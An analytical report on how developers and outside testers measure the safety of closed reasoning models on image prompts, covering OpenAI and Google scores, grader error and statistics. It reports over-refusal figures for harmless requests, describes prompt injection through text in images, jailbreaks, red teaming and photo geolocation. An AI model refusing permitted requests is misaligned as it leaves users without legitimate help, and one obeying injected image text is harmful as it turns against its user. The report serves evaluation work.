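# Image-input safety of closed frontier reasoning models: what developers and outside testers have reported

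## Reasoning models that take images, and how their safety is scored

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude accept images as well as text, so a user can attach a photograph, a screenshot or a scanned page and ask about it. The models behind these products usually reason at length in writing before they answer. Safety tests on prompts with images check whether the model gives dangerous help because the request is in the picture, whether it names a stranger or works out where someone lives, and whether text in the picture can redirect it.

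This report covers closed models, whose developers do not publish their weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine a model's output. Anyone can download and run an open model because its weights are published. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and offer these models only through their own apps and an API, which lets other software send prompts and receive answers. Outside testers can send prompts to a closed model and read its answers, but they cannot examine its internal workings or keep a copy.

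Without their own copy of a closed model, outside testers may be unable to check an old result. One name can cover several slightly different versions of a model. OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on the models' tests, risks and safeguards, includes comparison scores for the older model o1. According to a note in the card, those scores come from the latest version of o1 and may differ from the scores at launch. Developers also retire models. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT and deprecated them in the API, according to an update to its *Thinking with images* (2025), so experiments on either will become impossible to repeat.

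### The chain of thought, and images inside it

Developers train a reasoning model to produce a chain of thought, a long run of intermediate text, before it answers. Anthropic has called this mode extended thinking. OpenAI trains its models to do this with reinforcement learning: the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The o3 card also describes a safety use of this ability, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. The model learns to reason explicitly through written safety rules before it replies, and OpenAI claims that this makes its reasoning models better at resisting attempts to get round the rules. That claim needs separate evidence for images, because a model that misreads a photograph will apply a sound rule to the wrong facts.

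Until April 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models took in an image once and then reasoned about it in words. With o3 and o4-mini, the company introduced what it called "thinking with images". These models can call tools during their chain of thought to crop, zoom, rotate or enhance an image, then continue reasoning from the result. OpenAI's example was a photo of a notebook and the question of what was written on it, which o3 worked on for 20 seconds. According to the summary of its reasoning, o3 loaded the image, found the writing upside down, rotated it, and cropped the lower part for a closer look.

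The same chain of thought can include web searches. This matters for safety because a model can enlarge a blurred shop sign in the background of a photo and then look up the shop, using details too small for a casual viewer to notice. OpenAI reported 95.7% accuracy on V*, a benchmark that tests whether models can find small things in large images. It also listed weaknesses, including basic errors of perception and a tendency to take a different visual route on each try at the same problem, some of which end in a wrong answer. If a tester tries each image only once, the score will therefore include some of that randomness.

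By November 2026 image input had become ordinary. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 under 9 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup for programmers, says Fable 5.2 takes text and images and reasons before every answer, a step that can't be switched off. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts who can use it. Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) announced Google's newest model on 18 November. Neon accepts images, charts, PDFs, audio and video. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* lists four levels of thinking, from Low to Extra High, so a safety score for Neon means little unless the tester states the level. OpenAI's current pair, introduced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, came out on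 17 November, one generation after September's GPT-6 Astra.

### How an image can matter to safety

In the simplest case, a picture carries part of a harmful request. The question "how do I make this?" is harmless by itself, and a photograph of a weapon in a museum may be too, but together they form a request that the developer forbids. OpenAI's system card for o3 includes a test set of disallowed combinations of text and image, which a model can only pass by interpreting the two together.

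When an image shows a person, the model's answer can also harm that person, who has no part in the conversation. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to refuse to identify people from images. It also trains them to refuse what it calls ungrounded inference, which means drawing a conclusion about someone that neither the image nor the text can justify. Its examples include "Who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?"

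Models can also work out where a photo was taken. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now*, a journalist uploaded a holiday photo from Cascais, Portugal, with no obvious landmark or readable place name, and asked GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 to work from the visual evidence alone. Both named the town from the pattern of the paving stones in one corner. Both then wrongly placed a rock arch in Biarritz, France, on the Portuguese coast. The feature is useful for old, unlabelled photographs, as the journalist noted, but it would also be useful to a stalker. Photo location is awkward to score because refusal is much less obviously right than it is for a request for bomb-making instructions.

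Finally, a picture can contain instructions for the model, such as text in a screenshot or scanned letter that tells it to forward the user's files. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where users try to override the instructions of the developer or of OpenAI, from indirect injection, where the hostile text is in third-party material. Hostile text in an image counts as indirect injection if the user did not write it. The user is then the victim, and a test that looks only for harmful requests from users will miss the attack.

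### The scores and the judge

OpenAI's traditional score, not_unsafe, is the share of a model's answers that do not violate OpenAI's policy, so a perfect score is 1. The tester sends a set of prompts that ask for forbidden things, and a judge reads each answer. Recent system cards use a "safe completion" rate, which covers what the model did as well as what it wrote. This matters now that models can send emails and buy things.

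Outside researchers more often report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge scores as having drawn out a harmful answer. Lower is better. On the same prompts with the same judge, ASR would be 1 minus not_unsafe, but in practice the prompts differ. A not_unsafe test may consist of blunt requests, while an ASR usually comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make the model give help it was trained to refuse, so a model can have a not_unsafe of 0.99 and an ASR of 40%.

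The reported figure also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In one of its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the attacker *n* attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. For the same model, a paper that counts single attempts would report 2%, and one that counts requests for which any of the 50 attempts worked would report about 64%.

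A model's safety score depends on the judge that marks its answers. For the o3 card, the judge was an autograder, a model that marks another model's answers, and the section on refusals doesn't report how often it agreed with human markers. Judges can also apply different standards. OpenAI's refusal tests are scored on whether an answer violated policy, whereas its multi-turn jailbreak test for Astra is scored on whether the answer could meaningfully help someone do harm. A vague, useless reply to a forbidden question might fail the first and pass the second. With images, a judge that reads only the text of an exchange may miss the danger in advice about "the two bottles on the left" because it can't see the bottles. When scores are close to 1, the judge's mistakes become as large as the differences between models. For example, if it wrongly flags one safe answer in a hundred, a model that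 always answers safely scores 0.99.

A high not_unsafe score is also easy to get, because a model that refuses everything scores 1. OpenAI therefore pairs it with not_overrefuse, the share of harmless requests that the model answers. On OpenAI's text test, o3 scored 0.84 and o4-mini 0.81, so they refused 16% and 19% of harmless requests. These requests were close to forbidden topics (for instance, translating "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish), so the models would refuse a smaller share of harmless requests in everyday use.

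### What thirty prompts can show

In the extremist propaganda category of the o3 card's text tests, o3 and o1 both scored 1, and o4-mini scored 0.93. OpenAI explains in a note under the table that the category has only 30 prompts and that o4-mini correctly refused on 28 of them. A difference of two prompts is weak evidence for ranking the models.

If the 30 prompts are treated as a random draw from all requests of that type, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval for the true rate of safe answers. The interval contains every rate *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/30). For o4-mini, with 28 safe answers out of 30 (0.933), it runs from about 0.79 to 0.98. For the perfect 30 out of 30, it runs from about 0.89 to 1. The usual textbook formula is unreliable this close to 1. For 28 out of 30 it gives a range of 0.84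 to 1.02, which includes impossible rates above 1.

The two intervals overlap over most of their length. Randomly reassigning the 60 answers, two of them failures, between o3 and o4-mini would put both failures on the same model about half the time. With 300 prompts and the same failure rates, the intervals would be roughly 0.90 to 0.96 and 0.99 to 1, and one could then say that o4-mini did worse.

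That footnote contains the only prompt count in the card's refusal tables, including those for images, so nobody outside OpenAI can do the same calculation for the image results.

Running a small test set repeatedly does not make up for its size. In the card's section on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI does give confidence intervals, but warns that they can be too narrow on very small sets, especially when the model nearly always passes or fails. OpenAI calculates them by resampling the model's several attempts at each problem, which measures how consistent the model is on those problems but leaves out much of the uncertainty about how it would do on others.

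Test prompts are not a random sample either. OpenAI built its current benchmark of difficult requests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. For the fixed set of jailbreaks in the Astra card, it had attacker models write prompts to defeat past GPT models, and it acknowledged that low scores for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol were therefore expected. Some of Astra's lead must come from that choice. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of training, which is a good check on whether Astra had merely learned one attacker's patterns, but those prompts also targeted the older models.

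### The model and the product

ChatGPT combines a model with system-level safeguards, which are filters and monitors that can block a prompt before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. For its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes a separate safety model that checks all text and images going into the generator, then checks the finished picture, and blocks any input or output that violates policy.

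OpenAI ran the main safety tests of GPT-6 Astra with such safeguards off, to see how the model behaves by itself. In the system card's section on jailbreaks, OpenAI notes that the results measure only one layer of protection, and that classifiers in the product make a successful jailbreak much harder. It ran the tests for users under 18 with the teen protections on. Because the card includes both kinds of test, readers have to check which kind each table reports.

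If 10 of 100 attacks succeed against the bare model and a filter catches 8 of those 10, the developer's table will show an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% for the bare model, while an outside tester who attacks the product will find 2%. Both figures are correct. The outside tester usually cannot tell whether the model or the filter refused. The product can also be less safe than the bare model, because it may have web search and other tools that the laboratory test left out. Those tools could make a large difference when the task is to work out where a photograph was taken.

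Systems with filters can still refuse harmless requests. The o3 card reports a test of image-generation requests "with system mitigations", which covers image output, not image input. With o3 deciding what to refuse, the system scored 0.98 on not_unsafe, against 0.96 with the older model GPT-4o. On harmless requests it scored 0.55, against 0.86. OpenAI called this parity, which seems to me a fair description of only the not_unsafe scores.

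### Who publishes what

System cards are the main source on how a model behaves without filters, because only the developer can switch the filters off. Google calls its version a model card. OpenAI issues cards often. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) appeared on 7 October with its own section on vision, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. The cards contain little about images. The vision section of the Astra card consists of three sentences and a table. OpenAI also cautions there that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. Readers who want to follow progress from one model to the next have to use a single table in which OpenAI tested both.

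Academic papers supply most of the attack success rates. Researchers can publish the prompts and the judge's instructions, and can test the same images on models from rival companies, which developers seldom do in system cards. However, the researchers work through the API or the app, with whatever filters the developer is running at the time, and publication is slow compared with how long a model stays available. OpenAI will retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it generally withdraws models that are two generations old.

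Journalists test the product as the public gets it, often within days of a launch. The test with the Cascais and Biarritz photographs is typical. The journalist tried each picture once and already knew where it was taken. Such a test can show that a model is able to identify a town from its paving stones, but measuring how often it would succeed with other people's photographs takes hundreds of pictures.

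## OpenAI's tests of image prompts, from o1 to GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it compared them with o1 on forbidden requests that combined text and an image. On requests for exploitative sexual content, both new models got a perfect not_unsafe score of 1, and o1 got 0.97. On prompts where users show an intent to hurt themselves, o3 and o4-mini scored 0.99 and o1 scored 0.97. On requests for self-harm instructions, o3 scored 1, o4-mini 0.99 and o1 0.95.

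So o1 gave an unsafe answer to about one request for instructions in twenty, and o3 to almost none. Whether chance could explain that gap depends on the number of prompts, which OpenAI hasn't published. If two models each answer *n* prompts, a gap of *d* between their scores is statistically significant at the 5% level when

*n* > 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96/*d*)²

where *p* is the average of the two scores. Significance at this level means that two equally safe models would differ by that much less than 5% of the time. The gap between 0.95 and 1 needs about 75 prompts per model, and the gap between 0.97 and 0.99 needs about 380. The formula is only rough this close to 1, but it gives a sense of scale.

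OpenAI says this image test also covers over-refusal, but the table contains only not_unsafe scores. These don't measure how often the models refuse to discuss harmless photos, such as one of a swimmer or a bandaged arm.

### Naming strangers and guessing about them

For the same launch, OpenAI tested whether the models refuse to identify people in photos and whether they refuse to make ungrounded inferences about them. It ran each test with both ordinary and adversarial prompts. The card contains no examples of the adversarial prompts, but one might present the question as part of a game or invent an emergency.

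| Test | Prompts | o1 | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person identification | Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person identification | Adversarial | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Ungrounded inference | Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Ungrounded inference | Adversarial | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With ordinary prompts, all three models look equally good at protecting strangers. With harder prompts, o1 failed to refuse 23% of the time and o3 5%, a difference that doesn't appear in the top row. OpenAI's main image test in later system cards has only one level of difficulty, so its results may not show similar differences.

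On adversarial identification, about 30 prompts would be enough to show a significant difference between o1 and o3, and about 120 would be needed for o3 and o4-mini. On adversarial ungrounded inference, o1 scored 0.01 higher than o4-mini, and it would take more than 11,000 prompts to show that the difference was significant. OpenAI described the new models as on par with o1 or better, which fits the table. Compared with o1, o4-mini was better at withholding names but no better at resisting requests to guess about people.

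These tests count refusals, so they don't measure whether a model can recognise a face. A model that confidently gives the wrong name also fails, and its answer involves someone who isn't in the picture. The tests also don't score answers to the many harmless questions people ask about pictures of people, such as a blind user's request for a description of a family photo or a question about which king is in a painting. OpenAI explained its rule on ungrounded inference by saying that such answers can reinforce biases or be wrong, but the scores don't measure how often the rule prevents a useful answer.

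### A blind comparison by outside testers

OpenAI also hired or invited outside testers to look for weaknesses in how the models handle images, a practice known as red teaming. Their interface sent each prompt to GPT-4o (an older model that answers without a long chain of thought), o1, o3 and o4-mini, and showed the answers side by side without the models' names. The testers' task was to produce conversations with images in which at least one model gave an answer they considered unsafe. They then picked the least safe answer.

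OpenAI turned these choices into Elo ratings. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system to rank chess players, and AI researchers have borrowed it for comparing models. Each player has a rating, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected result of a game. If A has rating *R*_A and B has rating *R*_B, A's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. After each game, points move from the loser to the winner, and more move if the win was a surprise. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 and a single game can move at most 32 points. If a tester judges B's answer less safe than A's, B drops to 984 and A rises to 1,016. If the tester judges B's answer less safe again, A gains only 14.5 points because it was already rated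 higher.

A natural way to score four answers shown together is to count the chosen model as having lost to each of the other three. OpenAI says only that it calculated the ratings from "sequential" responses to the question. If it updated the ratings after every choice, later conversations counted for more than earlier ones.

According to OpenAI's summary, testers tended to see o3 and o4-mini as safer than o1, and preferred all the reasoning models to GPT-4o. This is good evidence in some respects, because people outside the company wrote the prompts and judged the answers without knowing which model was which, and every model received the same prompt.

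But the ratings don't measure how often any of the models fails, because testers kept only conversations in which something had gone wrong. If model A gives an unsafe answer in 1 conversation out of 100 and model B in 2 others, three conversations qualify and B loses two of them. If the models were much worse, with A failing in 20 conversations and B in 40 others, 60 would qualify and B would again lose two thirds of them. The gap is about 120 Elo points in both cases, although the models fail twenty times as often in the second.

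The rule also affects which conversations testers find. A conversation qualifies once the weakest of the four models gives an unsafe answer, so the tester has little reason to continue until the others do too. A stronger model's rating may therefore be based on attacks that were only good enough to beat a weaker one. Also, a model that refuses everything would rarely give the least safe of the four answers.

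OpenAI gave testers several near-final versions of o3 and o4-mini during the exercise and grouped the results. The rating for "o3" therefore covers a mix of versions, not specifically the model released to the public.

### Six categories of forbidden image request

Later in 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser, and introduced a new image test with it. Each prompt again combines text and an image into a request that the policy forbids. The prompts fall into six categories: hate, extremism, illicit activity, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content. OpenAI has used this test, or part of it, ever since.

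Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists the original GPT-5's scores in all six categories beside those of o3 and GPT-4o on its page *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*. GPT-5 Thinking scores higher than o3 in every category, including self-harm (0.996 against 0.982) and hate (0.968 against 0.935). The figures are second-hand, so small differences deserve little weight.

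GPT-4o does surprisingly well in the same list, beating o3 on hate (0.989 to 0.935) and on erotic content. o3 leads by about 0.025 on both illicit activity and attack planning. The outside testers clearly ranked GPT-4o last, but if Wizwand has copied the scores correctly, OpenAI's automated test shows no such clear ranking. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the testers could look for any weakness, while the automated test uses a fixed set of prompts.

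In October 2025 OpenAI changed how ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, responds to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August version with the 3 October version. Both scored 0.994 on self-harm images. On difficult text conversations, the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 for self-harm intent and from 0.805 to 0.890 for self-harm instructions.

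The older version already gave unsafe answers to only 0.6% of the image prompts, so even a large improvement in handling images could barely have lowered that rate. The update may also have improved only the model's handling of text.

### The fall on self-harm images in GPT-5.1

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported a drop in the score on self-harm images, from 0.976 for GPT-5 Thinking to 0.936 for its successor, GPT-5.1 Thinking. The share of unsafe answers rose from 2.4% to 6.4%. OpenAI called this a regression and wrote that it was working on improvements. In the other five categories, the new model scored within 0.015 of the old one.

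The fall of 0.040 may be partly noise, because the score of a single model also changed between the two autumn cards. The 3 October version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.994 on self-harm images in the October card and 0.975 in the November card. That difference of 0.019 is almost half the size of the fall.

The other results in the two tables make the regression more credible. The 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant also scored lower in November, and so did GPT-5 Thinking if Wizwand's figure for it is right. Without these results, the regression would look doubtful, because the fall is about twice the one known difference between repeat measurements, and a single repeat is a poor guide to the usual amount of noise. The last row of this table gives a later measurement of GPT-5.1 Thinking.

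| Model | Earlier self-harm score | Later self-harm score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.996 (Wizwand) | 0.976 (November 2025) |
| GPT-5 Instant, 15 August | 0.994 (October 2025) | 0.983 (November 2025) |
| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October | 0.994 (October 2025) | 0.975 (November 2025) |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.936 (November 2025) | 0.984 (July 2026) |

All three GPT-5 self-harm scores fell, by between 0.011 and 0.020, whereas random noise should push some scores up and others down. The two Instant versions held steady or rose in most other categories. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI made the self-harm test harder between the cards, by changing the prompts or making the grader stricter. That would lower the scores of GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking, because both come from the November table, but it can't easily explain why one did so much worse than the other.

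The number of answers behind each score also matters. OpenAI doesn't publish it, but two self-harm scores in the November table suggest a minimum. GPT-5 Thinking has 0.976 and the October version of Instant has 0.975, so their unrounded scores differ by at most 0.002. If both models gave *n* answers and the grader marked each answer safe or unsafe, two different scores must differ by at least 1/*n*, so *n* is at least 500.

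With 500 answers each, GPT-5 Thinking would have had 12 failures and GPT-5.1 Thinking 32. If the models were equally safe, each of those 44 failures would be equally likely to come from either one, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence that the models differ. OpenAI may have got the 500 answers by repeating a smaller set of prompts, in which case the answers are not independent. It also compared two new models with their predecessors in six categories, and in twelve comparisons at least one one-in-a-hundred result would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

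However, other results in the same card also suggest a regression. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.960 on self-harm images, also below every version of GPT-5 in the table. On text requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.950 and GPT-5 Thinking scored 0.979. The regression was therefore probably real, but the scores' three decimal places greatly overstate how precisely its size is known.

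Eight months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) included GPT-5.1 Thinking for comparison and gave it 0.984 on self-harm images. This was 0.048 above its earlier score, a rise larger than the fall OpenAI had originally reported. OpenAI may have fixed the model, since it had said it was working on the problem and takes its comparison scores from the latest version of each model. It may also have changed the prompts or the grader again. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from a different test.

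### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra

For the later models, one table in the GPT-5.6 card covers five generations of reasoning model, all measured for the same publication.

| GPT version | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Extremism | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.975 |
| Self-harm | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
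| Erotic content | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.986 |

Illicit activity and attack planning are missing. The vision section doesn't explain why, but every model in the November table had scored a perfect 1 on attack planning, so that category no longer showed any difference between them.

OpenAI found the GPT-5.6 models generally on par with their predecessors and described the minor regressions as not statistically significant. This is believable when each model is compared with the one before, but in the bottom row every model scored a little lower than its predecessor, and the total decline is larger. Scores of 0.999 and 0.998 in that row imply at least 800 answers per model, by the same reasoning as before. With 800 answers, GPT-5.1 Thinking would have had 1 failure and GPT-5.6 Sol 11. If the two models were equally safe, twelve failures would be split that unevenly less than 1%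 of the time. Here too the answers may include repeats, and choosing the steepest row after seeing the table makes the difference look more significant than it is. But if a developer tests each new model only against the last one, safety can decline gradually without any single drop looking significant.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI doesn't say which statistical test or significance level it used for the image scores. It does give both for its forecast of how the model would behave in ChatGPT: Fisher's exact test and a significance level of 10%.

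The scores are also lower for the versions that answer most people's questions. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, reports safety tests run at the lowest reasoning settings in use, which OpenAI chose because they account for the vast majority of usage. On self-harm images, the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.923, meaning about one answer in thirteen was unsafe, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and cheapest model of the family, scored 0.909. July's version of Sol scored 0.989, but the new versions differ from July's in more than the amount of reasoning, so the drop has several possible causes.

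GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced, first scored 0.868 on self-harm images, then 0.894 after an update in May and 0.938 after another in June. Its share of unsafe answers fell by more than half within a few months, though the model's name stayed the same. On extremism, Luna scored 0.930 against 0.982 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, so it gave almost four times as many unsafe answers. OpenAI called this a minor regression with "low statistical significance". It may be right about the significance, but the table doesn't rule out a real fourfold increase, which would not be minor.

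In September, OpenAI ran the same image test on GPT-6 Astra but reported the safe completion rate. It found that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a drop in the hate category was not statistically significant.

A lower score on hate is not surprising. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.999 there in July, so its successor could hardly do better, and one or two extra failures would be enough to produce a regression. But a difference that is "not significant" can still include a sizable increase in failures. If each model gave 1,000 answers and Sol failed once, Astra could fail seven times, scoring 0.993, without the difference being significant at the 5% level.

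Later that month OpenAI added results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models of the family. It reported that both performed comparably to their GPT-5.6 counterparts on images, except on erotic content, where they improved significantly. Results in that category had been slowly declining, so the newer models seem to have reversed at least some of the decline.

OpenAI's releases have continued, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, an October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and a separate card for a version of Luna dated 29 October.

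### What a score near 1 can show

A high score on this test is evidence that the model refuses most plain requests in which an image supplies part of the harm. The test can also reveal declines between models, as it did with GPT-5.1 Thinking, when OpenAI said publicly that it had a problem to fix.

The image test is much less useful for judging how safe a model is in absolute terms, because scores depend so much on how hard the prompts are. In November 2025, OpenAI said its standard text tests had become "relatively saturated", which is why it had built a benchmark of difficult requests. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.839 for hate on that benchmark and 0.980 on hate images in the same system card. The image prompts are probably easier, since nothing suggests that the model is better at spotting hate in pictures than in words. In July 2026, OpenAI was still describing the image test as the one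 it had introduced with ChatGPT agent.

The gap is wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored between 0.975 and 0.999 on the image test. When OpenAI later attacked it with a fixed set of text jailbreaks, it resisted only 5.8% of those on high-risk biology and 21.6% of those on moderate violence. These figures overstate Sol's weakness against an ordinary attacker because OpenAI aimed the jailbreaks at its older models, but they show that a model can refuse nearly all direct requests and still give in to most jailbreaks. The vision section of the Astra card contains no equivalent test of jailbreaks that include an image.

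Readers also can't tell from these tests how often ChatGPT gives unsafe answers about images in daily use. OpenAI now estimates this rate for text by having a new model regenerate the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, then labeling the results automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI excluded conversations with images or other media from these estimates.

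Then there are the mistakes of OpenAI's grading models, which go in both directions. Let *u* be the true share of unsafe answers, *s* the share of unsafe answers that the grader catches, and *f* the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. The share it reports as unsafe is then

*us* + (1 − *u*)*f*

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 0.986 on erotic images, which means the grader flagged 1.4% of its answers. If the grader catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, the true unsafe share is about 0.5%. If it catches only half of the unsafe answers and flags no safe ones, the true share is 2.8%. The same published score is therefore consistent with unsafe shares that differ by more than a factor of five.

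Some of these errors would cancel out when the same grader marks two models, which is another reason to trust comparisons within a table more than the scores themselves. But a grader from the same developer may also miss the same things as the model. If neither recognises an extremist symbol in a photograph, the model will answer as though the picture were harmless and the grader will pass the answer. The score won't reveal such mistakes, however many prompts OpenAI uses.

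OpenAI has good reasons to keep the prompts private. Many would be offensive or dangerous to publish, and public prompts could end up in training data and stop being a fair test. OpenAI could release other information without these risks, including the number of prompts in each category, how often human markers agree with the grader, and the share of harmless image requests that each model refuses. If readers knew the number of prompts, they could tell whether a drop from 0.982 to 0.930 on extremism meant that a model had become more dangerous or was due to chance.

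## What Google, Anthropic and other developers report on image prompts

OpenAI publishes the share of image prompts that a model answers safely. Google's model cards give only the change from an earlier model, so they can show that a new Gemini model broke Google's rules on image prompts more often than an older one, but not how often either did.

Google's model cards combine the results of image-prompt tests into one figure, called "Image to Text Safety". Google gives the model prompts with images, and an automated grader checks the written answers against the company's content policies. These policies cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, harassment, sexually explicit material, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus.

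Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compares two versions of that model with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The lab's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares two versions of a cheaper model with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The later figures in this table come from the lab's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). A plus sign means more violations.

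| Model | Compared with | Change on text prompts | Change on image prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 1.5 Pro | −7.0 | −0.8 |
| 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 1.5 Pro | −8.6 | −2.8 |
| 2.5 Flash, April 2025 preview | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | +9.6 |
| 2.5 Flash, general release | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +12.9 |
| 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +3.1 |
| 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | 0 |
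| 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | No change |

In seven of the eight rows, violations on image prompts rose more than violations on text prompts, fell less, or didn't fall when text violations did. Low starting rates may explain part of this. If a model breaks the rules on 3% of image prompts, its successor can improve by at most 3 points. That limit could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro improved less on images than on text, but not why Gemini 3 Pro got worse on images while improving on text.

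### What a change can show

Google describes these figures as an "absolute percentage increase or decrease", which is easy to misread. If a model's violation rate is 5%, a relative increase of 9.6% would bring it to about 5.5%, while an increase of 9.6 percentage points would bring it to 14.6%. Google must mean percentage points, because Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.7 Flash card uses the same phrase and labels the numbers "pp".

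A change in percentage points gives a minimum for the higher of the two violation rates, since neither can be below zero. If Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.9 points worse than its predecessor on image prompts, the grader must have flagged at least 12.9% of its answers to them. Gemini 3 Pro improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10.4 points on text, so the grader flagged at least 10.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to text prompts.

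Google gives the 12.9-point increase but not the violation rates before and after, which could be much higher. The increase might take a model from 1% to 13.9%, almost fourteen times as many violations, which would suggest that training had broken something that used to work. If the rate instead rose from 40% to 52.9%, about a third more, the older model was already failing on a large share of the test. Google could show which case applies by publishing both rates, without revealing any prompts.

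The figures also can't show which of two Gemini models is safer if Google compared them with different predecessors. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 2.8 points on images, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse by 12.9. If, hypothetically, Gemini 1.5 Pro had violated the policies on 20% of image prompts and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 2%, then 2.5 Pro would be at 17.2% and 2.5 Flash at 14.9%, so 2.5 Flash would be safer despite having got worse. Google had a reason to skip a generation in the Pro comparison, because it released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page.

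The changes between successive Gemini Flash models cannot be reliably added up, because Google revises its prompts and graders between model cards and warns that the results are not directly comparable. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.9 points worse than 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash was 2.3 points better than 2.5 Flash, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was level with 3 Flash. Adding these changes would put 3.5 Flash 10.6 points behind 2.0 Flash. But if the revised test was easier and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on only 4% of it, an improvement of 2.3 points would have removed more than half of the failures. Still, none of the later changes in the table comes close to offsetting the 2025 increase.

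Google doesn't publish the number of prompts, which matters most for the smaller changes. By the same rough formula as for OpenAI's scores, a rise of 12.9 points would be statistically significant with about 30 prompts per model if the old rate was near zero, and with about 115 if it was 40%. Gemini 3 Pro's rise of 3.1 points would need about 120 prompts per model to be significant if the old rate was zero, and about 820 if it was 10%. Google can easily run that many, but the cards don't show whether it did.

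### The rise in Gemini 2.5 Flash

In spring 2025, the safety figures for the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash made the news, partly because Google was planning to open Gemini to children under 13 with parental controls. OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, says the model produced 4.1% more unsafe text and 9.6% more unsafe "image captions" than its predecessor.

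The numbers match Google's card, but the wording is misleading. "9.6% more" sounds like a relative increase, when the increase was in percentage points. The wording also suggests that the test covers only captions, when it covers written answers to prompts with images. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a crowd and ask for an insulting story about the people in it.

The version that Google released generally did worse than the preview, with a rise of 12.9 points on images instead of 9.6. The model, the test or both may have changed. Google DeepMind writes that the June card uses improved evaluations, yet its figures for the preview match those in the April reports. If Google copied them from the older card instead of testing the preview again, it used different tests for the two versions.

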